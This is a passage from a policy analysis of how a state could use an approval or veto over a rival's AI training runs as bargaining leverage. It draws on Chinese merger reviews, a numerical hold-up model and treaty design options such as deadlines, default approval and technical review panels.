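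The chip would therefore have to start without the losing state's help. A neutral body could hold a key and sign the licence when the deadline passed, or the chip could accept a licence that the training state had received in advance. With an advance licence, as with any revocable licence, the chip's owner could block an order to stop. A neutral key-holder would avoid this problem, but both powers would have to trust it to sign only when the rules allow.

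The rest of the system would need the same protection. Governments would still have to appoint inspectors, replace compromised keys, approve software updates and license new generations of chips. If any of these decisions required consensus, a state that had lost its veto over training could regain much of it by blocking an inspector's appointment or a software update.

Governments would probably anticipate this and bargain harder before accepting such a lock. When Russia and China voted for resolution 2231, they accepted a procedure that they could later refuse to recognise. They refused in 2025, with few immediate consequences for themselves. A state that filled its data centres with locked chips would give up that option in advance.

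## Chinese merger reviews, 2018 to 2025

Chinese law gives the country's merger regulator a fixed time to rule on a deal, and the companies may go ahead if it doesn't answer. This should prevent open-ended delays like those Iraq's suppliers faced, but a delay can still end a deal before the deadline. In July 2018, during a tariff dispute, the American chipmaker Qualcomm gave up a $44 billion purchase because China had not answered, with almost three months left before the legal deadline.

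### Why foreign companies need China's consent

A merger between two foreign companies can raise prices for Chinese customers, so China, like the United States and the European Union, reviews deals made elsewhere. In 2023 a merger needed approval if, for instance, two of the companies had more than $117 million a year in revenue from China, according to Fox Business' *China's new tech weapon*. The government raised its thresholds in 2024, but the regulator can also review smaller deals.

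Companies comply because they want to keep selling in China, where Qualcomm earned nearly two-thirds of its revenue in 2017. A consultant told Fox Business that some companies were asking whether they could afford to leave the Chinese market to avoid such decisions. An AI developer could not avoid a training veto by leaving a market, because the veto would apply wherever its customers were.

The State Administration for Market Regulation took over China's merger reviews from the commerce ministry in 2018. The National People's Congress' *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) requires it to consider market shares, the effect on consumers and the effect on "the development of the national economy", a criterion that could cover almost any objection. The law firm Skadden's briefing *China Merger Control Process Should Remain Navigable Even if Tensions Rise* (2025) adds that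 the regulator consults Chinese competitors, industry associations and other government agencies. Skadden thinks China can use a review to win benefits for its consumers, and to delay or even end a strategic American deal.

### How a review outlasts its 180-day limit

The law divides a review into as many as three periods:

1. The regulator has 30 days from receiving complete documents to decide whether to look further.
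2. If it does look further, it has another 90 days to decide whether to prohibit the deal.
3. It can add up to 60 days if the companies agree, if their documents need checking or if circumstances have changed materially.

If the regulator misses its deadline, the companies may merge. The regulator must also give reasons for prohibiting a deal and publish the decision.

When 180 days were not enough, the regulator would ask the companies to withdraw and refile their application, according to ION Analytics. Refiling restarted the count. Companies that still hoped for approval had good reason to agree, because the regulator might prohibit the deal if they refused. *A Reflection on China's Merger Reviews*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, counted 22 deals that the regulator approved with conditions between 2016 and 2020. The companies refiled in 16 of them, and the 22 reviews took 276 days on average.

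Since 2022 the regulator has also been able to suspend the review period if the companies haven't supplied required documents, if a new fact needs checking, or if the companies ask for more time to discuss conditions. The period later resumes where it stopped, so the companies don't have to file a new application. But Conventus Law points out that the law sets no maximum length for a suspension.

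In the first ten months the regulator suspended fewer than ten reviews, under 1.5 per cent of the total, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. China Briefing's *China Merger Control Conditions* (2026) reports that suspensions routinely take reviews well past the legal limit. It covers only five large deals that China approved with conditions in 2025, so both accounts may be right. Most applicants never face a suspension, but companies with the largest and most sensitive deals often do.

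### Qualcomm and NXP

In October 2016 Qualcomm agreed to buy NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars and contactless payments. It later raised its offer from about $38 billion to $44 billion, and it told investors to expect approval by the end of 2017. Eight other jurisdictions approved the deal, according to Yicai Global, but China did not. Qualcomm had applied for review before the tariff dispute began, as KSL noted, so the dispute cannot explain the early part of the delay.

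In April 2018 Qualcomm and NXP refiled at the Chinese commerce ministry's request, according to Qualcomm (2018). They moved the end date of their contract from 25 April to 25 July, and Qualcomm promised to pay NXP a $2 billion termination fee if approval had not come by then. The ministry said the deal could damage competition and would take "a huge amount of time to investigate", as Caixin Global's *China Casts Doubt on Greenlighting Qualcomm-NXP Deal Before Deadline* (2018) reported.

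That same month the United States imposed a crippling ban on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and a Qualcomm customer. In May, Bloomberg's *China Is Said to Restart Review of Qualcomm's NXP Purchase* (2018) cited unnamed sources who said that officials had restarted the merger review after shelving it because of trade tensions. Two weeks later Fortune (2018) relayed reports that approval was days away, and suggested that it depended on what happened to ZTE. The United States lifted the ban after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and change its management, but China still did not approve the merger.

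In July 2018 the United States put a 25 per cent tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods. Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin called China's vice-premier, Liu He, on 25 July to ask for approval of Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, according to sources quoted by the South China Morning Post. The regulator had not responded when the contract expired that night, and Qualcomm owed NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

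Two days later the regulator said its own deadline was 15 August and that it was extending it to 14 October, according to Bloomberg's *China Deflects Blame for Qualcomm Nixing $44 Billion NXP Deal*. Those dates are 120 and 180 days after 17 April, which was in the week the companies refiled. By that count the contract expired on day 99, 21 months after Qualcomm announced the deal. The regulator had neither prohibited the merger nor missed a deadline, so it did not have to publish a decision with reasons.

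According to Fox Business' *China denies Qualcomm delay linked to US tariff spat*, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the case had "nothing to do with Chinese-U.S. trade friction". The regulator said Qualcomm's latest proposal had not solved the competition problems. Mnuchin told CNBC he was "very disappointed" and that the United States wanted fair treatment for its companies, but he avoided saying whether the trade dispute was to blame (Heavey, 2018, *U.S. Treasury chief*). Qualcomm's chief executive, Steve Mollenkopf, suspected "bigger forces at play here than just us".

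The deal raised real competition concerns. Qualcomm was strong in smartphone chips and NXP in contactless payment, and Chinese companies feared that Qualcomm would extend its patent licensing into mobile payments and self-driving cars. The European Union had also attached conditions to the deal. But another law firm's analysis, McDermott's *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP*, concluded that Qualcomm could probably have addressed these concerns and that trade tensions plausibly contributed to the outcome.

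McDermott also thought the case was an outlier. Caixin Global's *Qualcomm’s NXP Purchase Scrapped After Deadline Passes* (2018) noted that China approved two other chip deals involving American companies during the dispute. Clifford Chance's *Antitrust in China and across the region* (2018) found that the regulator reviewed over 20 per cent more cases that quarter than a year earlier. These facts are evidence against a general slowdown, but a government looking for leverage could have gained it by delaying a single $44 billion deal.

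The best evidence of a link came in December 2018, when Trump and Xi agreed to a tariff truce in Buenos Aires. The White House statement on the truce added that Xi was "open to approving" the merger if the companies brought it to him again. The wording is the White House's, but if it is accurate, Xi could decide a merger case himself and was willing to discuss it in a trade negotiation. It doesn't prove that China had withheld approval in July to win something. Qualcomm told Reuters that it considered the matter closed, so China had nothing left to offer, as in Macedonia after the peacekeepers went home.

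### Synopsys and Ansys

Synopsys, an American company, sells chip-design software. In January 2024 it agreed to buy Ansys, which makes engineering software, for $35 billion. By June 2025 the American and European authorities had approved the deal, but China had not. By then the United States had also restricted sales of chip-design software to China during the dispute over rare earths.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
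|---|---|
| 29 May | The US Commerce Department restricts Synopsys's sales to China |
| June | The Financial Times reports that China has postponed its approval of the merger |
| 2 July | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| 14 July | China approves the merger with conditions |
| 15 July | The companies' contract reaches its deadline, which they could extend to January |
| 17 July | The merger closes |

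The company's statement, Synopsys (2025), confirms the dates of the American restrictions, and MLex's *Synopsys-Ansys merger approved by China's SAMR with conditions* (2025) gives the date of the Chinese approval. Only the postponement relies on unnamed sources. Two people told the Financial Times, in a report copied on SemiWiki, that the review had reached its final stage and that they had expected the deal to go through by the end of June. If they were right, the delay lasted about two weeks.

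China approved the merger twelve days after the United States lifted its restrictions, and retaliation would explain the timing. But the regulator also approved it one day before the contract's deadline, and negotiators often settle when time is running out. The regulator also had a legitimate reason to wait and see whether the restrictions would last. One of China's conditions was that the merged company honour all its existing customer contracts, which would have been difficult in China while the United States restricted the sales.

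The regulator approved at least one American deal before the software restrictions ended. In June it cleared the American crop trader Bunge's purchase of its rival Viterra, as Skadden's *China Is Clearing More Global Deals* (2025) reported. But blocking a grain deal would have been a poor way to respond to software restrictions, so the approval is weak evidence of how the regulator treated Synopsys.

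China also ordered the two companies to sell some of their software businesses and, for ten years, not to force customers to buy their products together. Such conditions give the regulator a reason to reopen a case it has already approved. By September 2025 it had begun an in-depth investigation into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions of its earlier approval to buy the networking company Mellanox. That step followed trade talks in Madrid, so the timing again suggests a link to the talks but doesn't prove one. A state that approved a rival's training run with conditions could similarly reopen its approval later, when the developer had more to lose.

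### Whether American deals wait longer

Chinese reviews are usually quick, and most have nothing to do with politics. In *A Reflection on China's Merger Reviews*, Wang and colleagues report that 98 per cent of cases from 2008 to 2020 ended in unconditional approval. Among the 22 deals that China approved with conditions between 2016 and 2020, those involving chips took 230 days on average and the others 293. But China attached conditions to chip deals more often, in 8.3 per cent of cases compared with 1 per cent for all deals.

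In an undergraduate thesis, *China SAMR's Review Process in Cross-Border Technology M&A*, Paknia (2026) similarly finds 2.5 times as many technology and chip deals among the conditional approvals as one would expect. This could reflect industrial policy, or it could be because a few companies dominate many chip markets, which would worry any competition regulator. Neither study separates American buyers from others, and no published study of review times appears to do so.

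In *China Merger Control*, Monaghan, Ren and Wang (2025), two lawyers and an economist who work on mergers, argue that people exaggerate the role of politics. They point out that China prohibited only three of the 5,781 mergers it reviewed up to the end of 2023, and that about 20 people handle these reviews, compared with 117 at the European Commission, which has about half as many cases. Staff shortages could therefore account for a lot of delay. They are also very hard to tell apart from deliberate delay, since an overworked office can choose to leave a particular case until last.

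China never ruled on Qualcomm's bid, so the bid counts neither as one of the three prohibitions nor toward the average review time. The same is true of Intel's bid for the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor, which Intel abandoned in August 2023 after a long wait for China's decision. Statistics on completed reviews therefore leave out deals that companies abandoned because of delay.

In the Intel case, there is some evidence of linkage beyond timing. In the spring of 2023, people close to the reviews said that the regulator would approve some American deals only if the companies sold in China the products they sold in other countries, according to Fox Business. This would counter American export controls. Fox Business did not say whether Intel received this demand. If the report is right, the regulator explicitly tied merger approval to products affected by those controls. A company could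 not comply where American law forbade the sales, so only the American government could make the concession.

### When the applicant's own deadline runs out first

A deadline limits a reviewer's ability to use delay as leverage only if a missed deadline means approval and the reviewer cannot restart the clock. Under Chinese law, a missed deadline did mean approval, but the reviewer could restart the clock by asking the companies to refile. Qualcomm could have relied on default approval only after 180 days without a decision or another request to refile, but its contract allowed only 99 days.

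The companies had set the 25 July deadline themselves. China could stop the merger without a veto by waiting until then, and could afterwards express regret. Isaac Stone Fish of the Asia Society told Bloomberg that this gave Beijing "somewhat plausible deniability", because it could say that Qualcomm had not supplied enough information.

Companies have good reasons to set such dates. Mollenkopf said he wanted to bring certainty to the process and move on. Qualcomm's shares rose 7 per cent after it dropped the deal and promised to spend up to $30 billion buying back stock, so its investors apparently did not think the alternative to the deal was bad.

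An AI developer would have similar dates in its contracts. It might rent chips for six months, or have investors whose commitment lapses at the end of the year. If its rental ran out on day 50 of a 60-day review, the vetoing state could stop the run without refusing it. McDermott advises merging companies to agree on a flexible end date, and Synopsys had one that let it wait until January. But a developer wanting the same flexibility would have to keep paying for thousands of reserved chips while it waited.

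## A withheld training approval, worked through with numbers

China's merger regulator never had to reject Qualcomm's deal, because delay hurt the company far more than it hurt the regulator. A state that delayed approving a rival's AI training would have similar leverage. How much it could demand would depend on how much each week of delay hurt the rival and how long the rival would wait before leaving the agreement.

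Suppose American companies have built the data centres for a frontier training run, and an AI agreement requires China's signature before the run can start. China has no real objection to the run but wants something unrelated in return. Every figure in this table is an assumption:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost to the United States of each week's delay | $0.5 billion |
| Cost to the United States of leaving the agreement | $12 billion, once |
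| China's share of the gains from a deal | One half |
| American runs that need approval each year | Four |
| What China loses by signing or gains by refusing | Nothing |

The loss to the United States from leaving includes sanctions, the need to replace locked chips, and the end of any limits on China's training.

### What a deadline changes

If the agreement gives China no deadline, the United States can pay, wait or leave. Waiting for 24 weeks would cost as much as leaving, so the United States should leave at once if it expects China to refuse for longer than that. The most it can lose is therefore $12 billion. China can extract up to half of that, or $6 billion, by the hold-up formula introduced with Hawaiian sugar.

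Now suppose that approval is automatic after four weeks. A refusal then costs the United States $2 billion, and China can extract $1 billion per run, or $4 billion over the four runs in a year. For any deadline, the amount is

**concession = ½ × the smaller of (weeks of delay × $0.5 billion) and $12 billion**

| Deadline for China's answer | American loss from a refusal | Most that China can extract for one run |
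|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 4 weeks | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 12 weeks | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 24 weeks | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| 36 weeks | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| None | $12 billion | $6 billion |

A deadline longer than 24 weeks makes no difference, because the United States would leave before it arrived. A short deadline may give China even less than the table shows, because a developer that knows its plans a month ahead can apply four weeks before its chips are ready and lose nothing while it waits.

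### What a week of delay costs

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. At $0.5 billion a week, a six-week delay would cost $3 billion.

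Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of whether that is realistic. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $0.35 billion a week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). They cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $0.75 billion a week, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

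Some of this spending pays for answering customers' requests, which would continue while approval for a new model was withheld. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts that share at less than a third of the first-half bill. If the split was similar in the third quarter, at least $0.5 billion a week went to other computing, mostly research. Stopping a training run would not waste all of that money, because many of the idle chips could do other work.

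Idle chips cost a developer more if it rented them at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's statement that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic has also signed commitments worth about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A developer with commitments like these would still owe most of the money if a rival refused to approve its training run.

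Lost sales could matter as much as idle chips. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, 2026). The company's quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion between the second and third quarters (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), which is an increase of about $0.4 billion in average weekly revenue. If holding back a new model for a week delayed all such growth by a week, the company would lose about $0.4 billion of sales over the next quarter. It would lose less than that in profit, since it would also save the cost of serving those customers.

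So $0.5 billion a week is probably high for one stopped run at one company, but it may be low for a country, because a veto could delay several companies and a government might also want the models for its armed forces or scientists.

The loss from the delay looks much smaller when measured in progress towards more capable AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that this estimate covers a pause in pretraining while research continues, and says the estimate is probably a little too low. A government that cared mainly about reaching those capabilities first would give up little to avoid a delay of a few days.

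Delays to research itself have a larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait before using each new model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies applied it to every new model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone AI that far exceeds human abilities by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. A state whose consent was needed to use new models in research might therefore have more leverage than one that could only stop large training runs.

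### Why a voluntary delay is an imperfect guide

Anthropic chose when to delay, presumably at a time when waiting would do it little harm. It also kept selling its existing models and moved more than 100 technical employees to related work and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. A developer waiting for foreign approval would find it harder to reassign its staff, because it wouldn't know when, or whether, the approval would come.

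The company also benefited from the delay. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of the files that contain it. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors were reacting to the whole essay, not just the delay, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. A delay that China imposed to win a tariff cut would bring none of these benefits.

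Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back at all. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage, and a commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

In one respect, though, a delay hurts a company more than the same delay would hurt its country. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic falls behind another American company, the United States loses much less than Anthropic does. A Chinese veto would delay all the American companies together, so no other American company could make up the country's loss.

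A government might even welcome the delay. Lifland thinks AI companies should pause research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China, and that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A president who agreed with Amodei might offer large concessions to end a delay, while one who agreed with Lifland might offer none as long as China was waiting too.

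### Repeated demands

Without a deadline, China could extract $6 billion, but not for every run. Four such payments in a year would cost the United States $24 billion, twice the cost of leaving. If the United States expected China to ask again, it should pay the first $6 billion only in return for a credible promise that covered later runs.

Smaller demands are easier to repeat. With a four-week deadline, each $1 billion demand is small compared with the $12 billion cost of leaving. Past payments don't affect the next decision, so the United States could keep paying until it had spent more than leaving would have cost. With four runs a year, its payments would total $12 billion after three years.

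The United States may do better to refuse the first demand. It would lose $2 billion by waiting for the deadline, instead of $1 billion by paying, but if the refusal convinced China to stop asking, the United States would recover the extra $1 billion by the next run. China would know this, and might hold up a second run to find out whether the United States would refuse again.

How much a deadline protects the United States also depends on how many approvals each run needs. With four approvals a year and a four-week deadline for each, China can delay training for 16 weeks a year. If each run also needed two renewals with the same deadline, China could delay training for 48 weeks a year. The United States would then do better to leave the agreement, so the deadline would no longer reduce what China could demand.

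### When both sides have a veto

Most proposals that give China a veto would give the United States one as well. Suppose a Chinese run and an American run are both awaiting approval, and each week of delay costs China $0.2 billion. If both governments refuse to sign for four weeks, the United States loses $2 billion and China $0.8 billion. Signing both approvals avoids this combined loss of $2.8 billion, and splitting the savings equally leaves each country $1.4 billion better off than if neither had signed. The United States therefore pays China $0.6 billion, rather than the $1 billion it would have paid without a veto of its own.

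If delay hurt both countries equally, neither could demand concessions from the other. If it hurt China more, China would have to make concessions. The American veto protects the United States only to the extent that China is in a hurry, and a country that is behind might be in less of a hurry if it can catch up by copying what the leader has already done.

The two runs also have to be awaiting approval at the same time. If China trained one frontier model for every four American ones, the United States could use its veto in only one of the four negotiations. It would pay $3.6 billion over the year, only slightly less than the $4 billion it would pay without a veto. China could also schedule its runs for times when neither government wanted anything from the other.

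Without deadlines, the side that loses less from delay can usually hold out longer. After 24 weeks, the United States would have lost $12 billion and China $4.8 billion. A mutual veto could reduce the size of demands but make standoffs more common, because either side could then stop the other's training over an unrelated dispute.

### Retaliation, hidden compute and third countries

The United States could retaliate without a training veto by withholding chip-design software, as it did in 2025 during the shortage of magnets. Suppose a ban on this software costs China $0.4 billion a week and American exporters $0.1 billion. A four-week standoff would then cost the United States $2.4 billion and China $1.6 billion, and the price of China's signature would fall from $1 billion to $0.4 billion. If the ban cost both countries the same amount, the price would stay at $1 billion, but both would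 lose more in the standoff. China could also respond with its own ban.

Hidden compute would also change the bargain. Suppose the United States has a secret data centre that can do the training run at half speed, so each week of delay costs it only $0.25 billion. With a fair split, the price of avoiding a four-week delay would be $0.5 billion. China doesn't know about the data centre, so it still asks for $1 billion, as much as the delay would actually cost the United States. The United States gains nothing by paying, but it can't explain why without admitting that it has broken the agreement. If China had the secret data centre instead, each week of a mutual veto would cost it only $0.1 billion, and its price for four weeks would rise from $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion.

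Each week of delay also costs more if countries outside the agreement are catching up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A government with a long lead over everyone might ignore the first few weeks of a delay and worry more about each later one. Suppose the threat from third countries adds an average of $0.25 billion a week. China could then demand $1.5 billion under a four-week deadline. Without a deadline, China could still demand only $6 billion, because the United States could leave the agreement and start training at once. However, the United States would be ready to leave after 16 weeks instead of 24.

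### Why a demand over Taiwan should fail

Suppose China asks the United States to end arms sales to Taiwan, and the American government regards that as a loss of $100 billion. The United States should never agree to this in return for a training approval, however much China values the concession. If there is no deadline for approval, leaving the agreement would cost it $12 billion. If approval is automatic after four weeks, it can stay in the agreement and wait, at a cost of $2 billion.

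China would probably understand this, so such a demand might be a way to block the training run. By asking for a concession that no president could make, China could appear willing to negotiate while its own companies caught up.

A smaller demand is more likely to succeed. China might ask the president to postpone one arms sale by two months, or to lower the tariff on one product. The president might think this would cost much less than $1 billion, especially because a postponed sale would mostly harm Taiwan. China could then divide a large concession into small ones and ask for one with each approval. A government that would have left the agreement over an open demand to abandon Taiwan might accept a dozen postponements, which could leave Taiwan with much weaker defences.

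The cost of leaving limits what China can demand, so making it harder to leave raises the limit. At the 2025 price given in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, $12 billion would buy about 384,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If American data centres contained a million chips that could not train without China's signature, replacing them at that price would cost about $31 billion, even if a supplier could deliver them quickly. With no deadline, China could then demand more than $15 billion.

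The comparison with leaving applies even though governments do not put a dollar value on Taiwan, because they still have to decide which of the two outcomes is worse.

### How a misjudged demand could end the agreement

The example so far has assumed that China knows what leaving would cost the United States. In practice, China would have to guess. Suppose it thinks the cost is equally likely to be any amount from $6 billion to $18 billion. It makes one final demand, with no deadline, and the United States pays if leaving would cost more than the demand.

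A demand for $6 billion is certain to succeed. A demand for $9 billion has a three-in-four chance of success, so it brings in $6.75 billion on average, and no other demand brings in more. If China cares only about the money, it should therefore demand $9 billion and accept a one-in-four chance of ending the agreement, even though both countries could avoid that outcome by settling on a lower price.

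China would be more careful if it valued the agreement. Suppose it would lose $6 billion if the United States left, perhaps because it fears an unrestricted American AI programme. It would then do best to ask for the safe $6 billion. The vetoing state's own stake in the agreement may thus be the main protection against reckless demands, and a state that joined mostly to slow its rival would have little at stake.

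The United States could also wait too long. After ten weeks it has lost $5 billion, but leaving still costs $12 billion. If its diplomats believe approval is only a month away, another month costs just $2 billion, so it makes sense to wait. The same reasoning will apply a month later. By the time the government concludes that China will never sign, it may have lost far more than $12 billion and still have to pay the cost of leaving.

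It could avoid the worst of this by deciding in advance to leave after 24 weeks. If approval came earlier, it would have been right to wait. If approval never came, it would lose $24 billion in total, twice what it would have lost by leaving on the first day. But announcing the date would put pressure on both governments. China might doubt that the Americans meant it, and the American president might feel obliged to leave even if a deal was close.

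### Why a state might refuse to join

Before joining, the United States can avoid all these costs by staying out. Suppose the agreement would last one year and bring the United States $5 billion in greater safety and other benefits. If the United States expects China to demand $6 billion during the year, it would lose $1 billion by joining. With a four-week deadline, it would expect to pay at most $4 billion, so it would gain at least $1 billion.

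It might still join without a deadline if it thought China unlikely to use the veto as leverage. On these figures, joining is worthwhile as long as the chance of a $6 billion demand is below about 83 per cent. But that chance would be hard to estimate, and a legislature asked to approve the treaty would probably remember China's restrictions on magnet exports and might assume the worst.

The United States could also join the agreement and protect itself by delaying a large data centre until China had approved the run, or by keeping some of its chips in a country outside the agreement. Either choice would reduce what China could demand, but the first would slow American AI development and the second would weaken the agreement's limits.

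China would also lose if the United States stayed out. It could not collect $6 billion from a country that never signed, and it would get no limits on American training. If it valued those limits, it would have good reason to accept a deadline while the treaty was still being negotiated, because giving up some future leverage could persuade the United States to join.

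## What the cases suggest for approval rules on AI training

Each row of this table describes an approval that one side could withhold from another.

| Case | What a state could withhold | What it wanted | If nobody acted | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1887 | A new guarantee of duty-free sugar | Pearl Harbor | Free trade went on, but either side could end it at a year's notice | None | The United States got the harbour |
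| UN membership, 1955 | Votes for applicants | Admission of other applicants | Applicants stayed out | None | Sixteen countries joined in one deal |
| Guatemala, 1997 | UN observers | Less support for Taiwan at the UN | No observers | None | A reported promise, then approval after ten days |
| Macedonia, 1999 | Renewal of a UN mission | An end to relations with Taiwan | The mission ended | Expiry of the mandate | The mission ended, and Macedonia dropped Taiwan 28 months later |
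| Iraq, before May 2002 | Release of contracts on hold | Votes for new sanctions rules | Goods stayed blocked | None | China and Russia accepted the rules, for disputed reasons |
| Iraq, after May 2002 | Approval of goods on a list | No known demand | Goods went through | Ten working days at each stage | Reviewers cleared most contracts but held others up with questions |
| Bosnia, 2002 | Renewal of a UN mission | Immunity from the International Criminal Court | The mission ended | Expiry of the mandate | A one-year exemption, renewed once |
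| Qualcomm, 2018 | Approval of a merger | Nothing stated, perhaps trade concessions | The companies could merge | 180 days, but refiling restarted the count | Qualcomm gave up on day 99 |
| Iran talks, 2022 | Russia's consent to a revived agreement | Protection from sanctions over Ukraine | No agreement | None | Narrow guarantees in a text that never took effect |
| Chips and magnets, 2025 | Export licences | The other side's exports | No exports | None | Each side released some exports |
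| Iran sanctions, 2025 | Continued relief from UN sanctions | Iranian concessions on its nuclear programme | Sanctions returned | 30 days | Sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them |
| Arms for Taiwan, 2026 | Formal notice to Congress | Unstated concessions from China | No sale | None | No announced concession |

In nine of the twelve cases, the party that needed consent got nothing if nobody acted, so the state withholding consent could wait. Demands also tended to come after the other side had made plans that depended on the answer. Hawaii already had its plantations, Guatemala's ceasefire could not begin without the observers, and the negotiators in Vienna had almost finished their text.

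Modest demands usually worked faster than large ones, as China found with Guatemala and Macedonia. The exception is Hawaii, which gave up a harbour because nearly all its sugar went to one country.

The cases differ most in what the refusing state gained by refusing. Few refusals brought the kind of benefit a state would get from stopping a rival's training run. The closest case is Nvidia's H20 chip, which the United States had a security reason to withhold but still included in its deal for magnets. So even a state with a reason to keep refusing may trade its consent for something else, although in that case an American company was also pressing for the chip sales.

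These cases show which rules made it easier for governments to use approval powers as leverage in other disputes. They can't show how often this happens, since most of them attracted attention because someone suspected a political demand.

### Default approval and time limits

Under default approval, a developer could start a training run, say, 30 days after filing its plan if it had received no answer. To stop the run, the rival would have to refuse openly rather than ignore the application, and other governments could ask why.

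If default approval applies only when the rival stays silent, the rival can refuse just before the deadline and keep its whole veto. Default approval reduces hold-up much more if it also applies to deadlock, because a refusal then delays the training run only until a fixed date, unless an independent body upholds it.

A reviewer can avoid a deadline by calling the application incomplete, so the review period never starts, or by asking another question whenever time is about to run out. Reviewers had both options in Iraq and in Chinese merger cases. An AI agreement could have a neutral registry decide when an application is complete. It could also require the reviewer to send all its questions in the first ten days and limit the review to a fixed period, perhaps 45 days, that no question could extend. Qualcomm's experience suggests that this period should be shorter than the deadlines in developers'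 contracts for chips and finance.

An absent inspector can delay a training run as much as one who refuses to sign. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the data centre. China could stop an American run by not sending anyone, and the United States could keep a Chinese inspector out by refusing a visa and then blame China for the absence. A default rule would need to let the run go ahead if the reviewing state sends nobody, but make it wait if the training state keeps the inspector out.

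Developers could also abuse a deadline. A company could submit a huge amount of training code and rewrite it in the third week, or several companies could apply on the same day, so that the rival's experts ran out of time. Restarting the count after any important change would encourage developers to submit finished plans. Limiting how many applications are under review at once would help when many arrive together, but developers from the same country would then have to queue.

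### Listed grounds and technical reviewers

The UN's membership rules listed the permitted grounds for refusal but gave nobody the power to enforce them. An AI agreement could give that power to a panel of technical reviewers. A refusal would then block a training run only if it rested on a listed fact, such as the run taking place where inspectors could not see the chips.

Limiting objections to a list of measurable grounds would prevent a state from openly making demands about Taiwan or tariffs. The state could still hide such a demand behind a technical objection, but reviewers can measure the size of a training run and would soon reject a false claim about it. They would have more trouble judging the dangers that matter most, which depend on what the finished system can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by those capabilities, but that nobody can confidently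 predict them before training. The list will therefore miss some real dangers. Adding a broad ground such as "unacceptable risk" would cover them, but would also restore most of the rival's veto.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal, would let a national regulator or treaty body refuse to renew a licence because of current risk, failure to follow safety rules, or "legal status". The last ground is broad and might cover a company under sanctions. A government could then put a rival's developer on a sanctions list over an unrelated dispute and refuse to renew its licence on a permitted ground.

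A state that dislikes the reviewers can also withhold their funding. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries have given up such weapons, was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that this was largely because the United States had not paid, and that the organisation might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Unpaid dues weaken inspectors whatever a state's reason for not paying. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on contributions from the two powers on its Executive Council, so either could severely weaken the technical body by not paying. The two governments could reduce this risk by paying several years' costs into a fund at the start.

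The two governments would also have to agree on who the reviewers are. Each might name two, and those four could choose three more from other countries. If they failed to agree within a month, the registry could draw the remaining names by lot from a list both governments accepted when they signed. Without a fallback like this, a state could avoid an unfavorable ruling by preventing the panel from forming.

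### A reversed veto and the chemical weapons rule

With a reversed veto, a training run would go ahead unless enough states voted to stop it. If an agreement had only two member states and both had to vote against a run to stop it, neither could stop the other's runs, because the state doing the training would never vote against its own. A reversed veto makes sense for training only if states outside the dispute have votes.

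The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a rule of this kind for surprise inspections, called challenge inspections. Any member can ask for one anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows the council to stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the state that asked nor the state under suspicion can vote, and the council's discussions may not delay the inspectors. If the council later finds that a state abused its right to ask, it considers whether that state should pay some of the costs.

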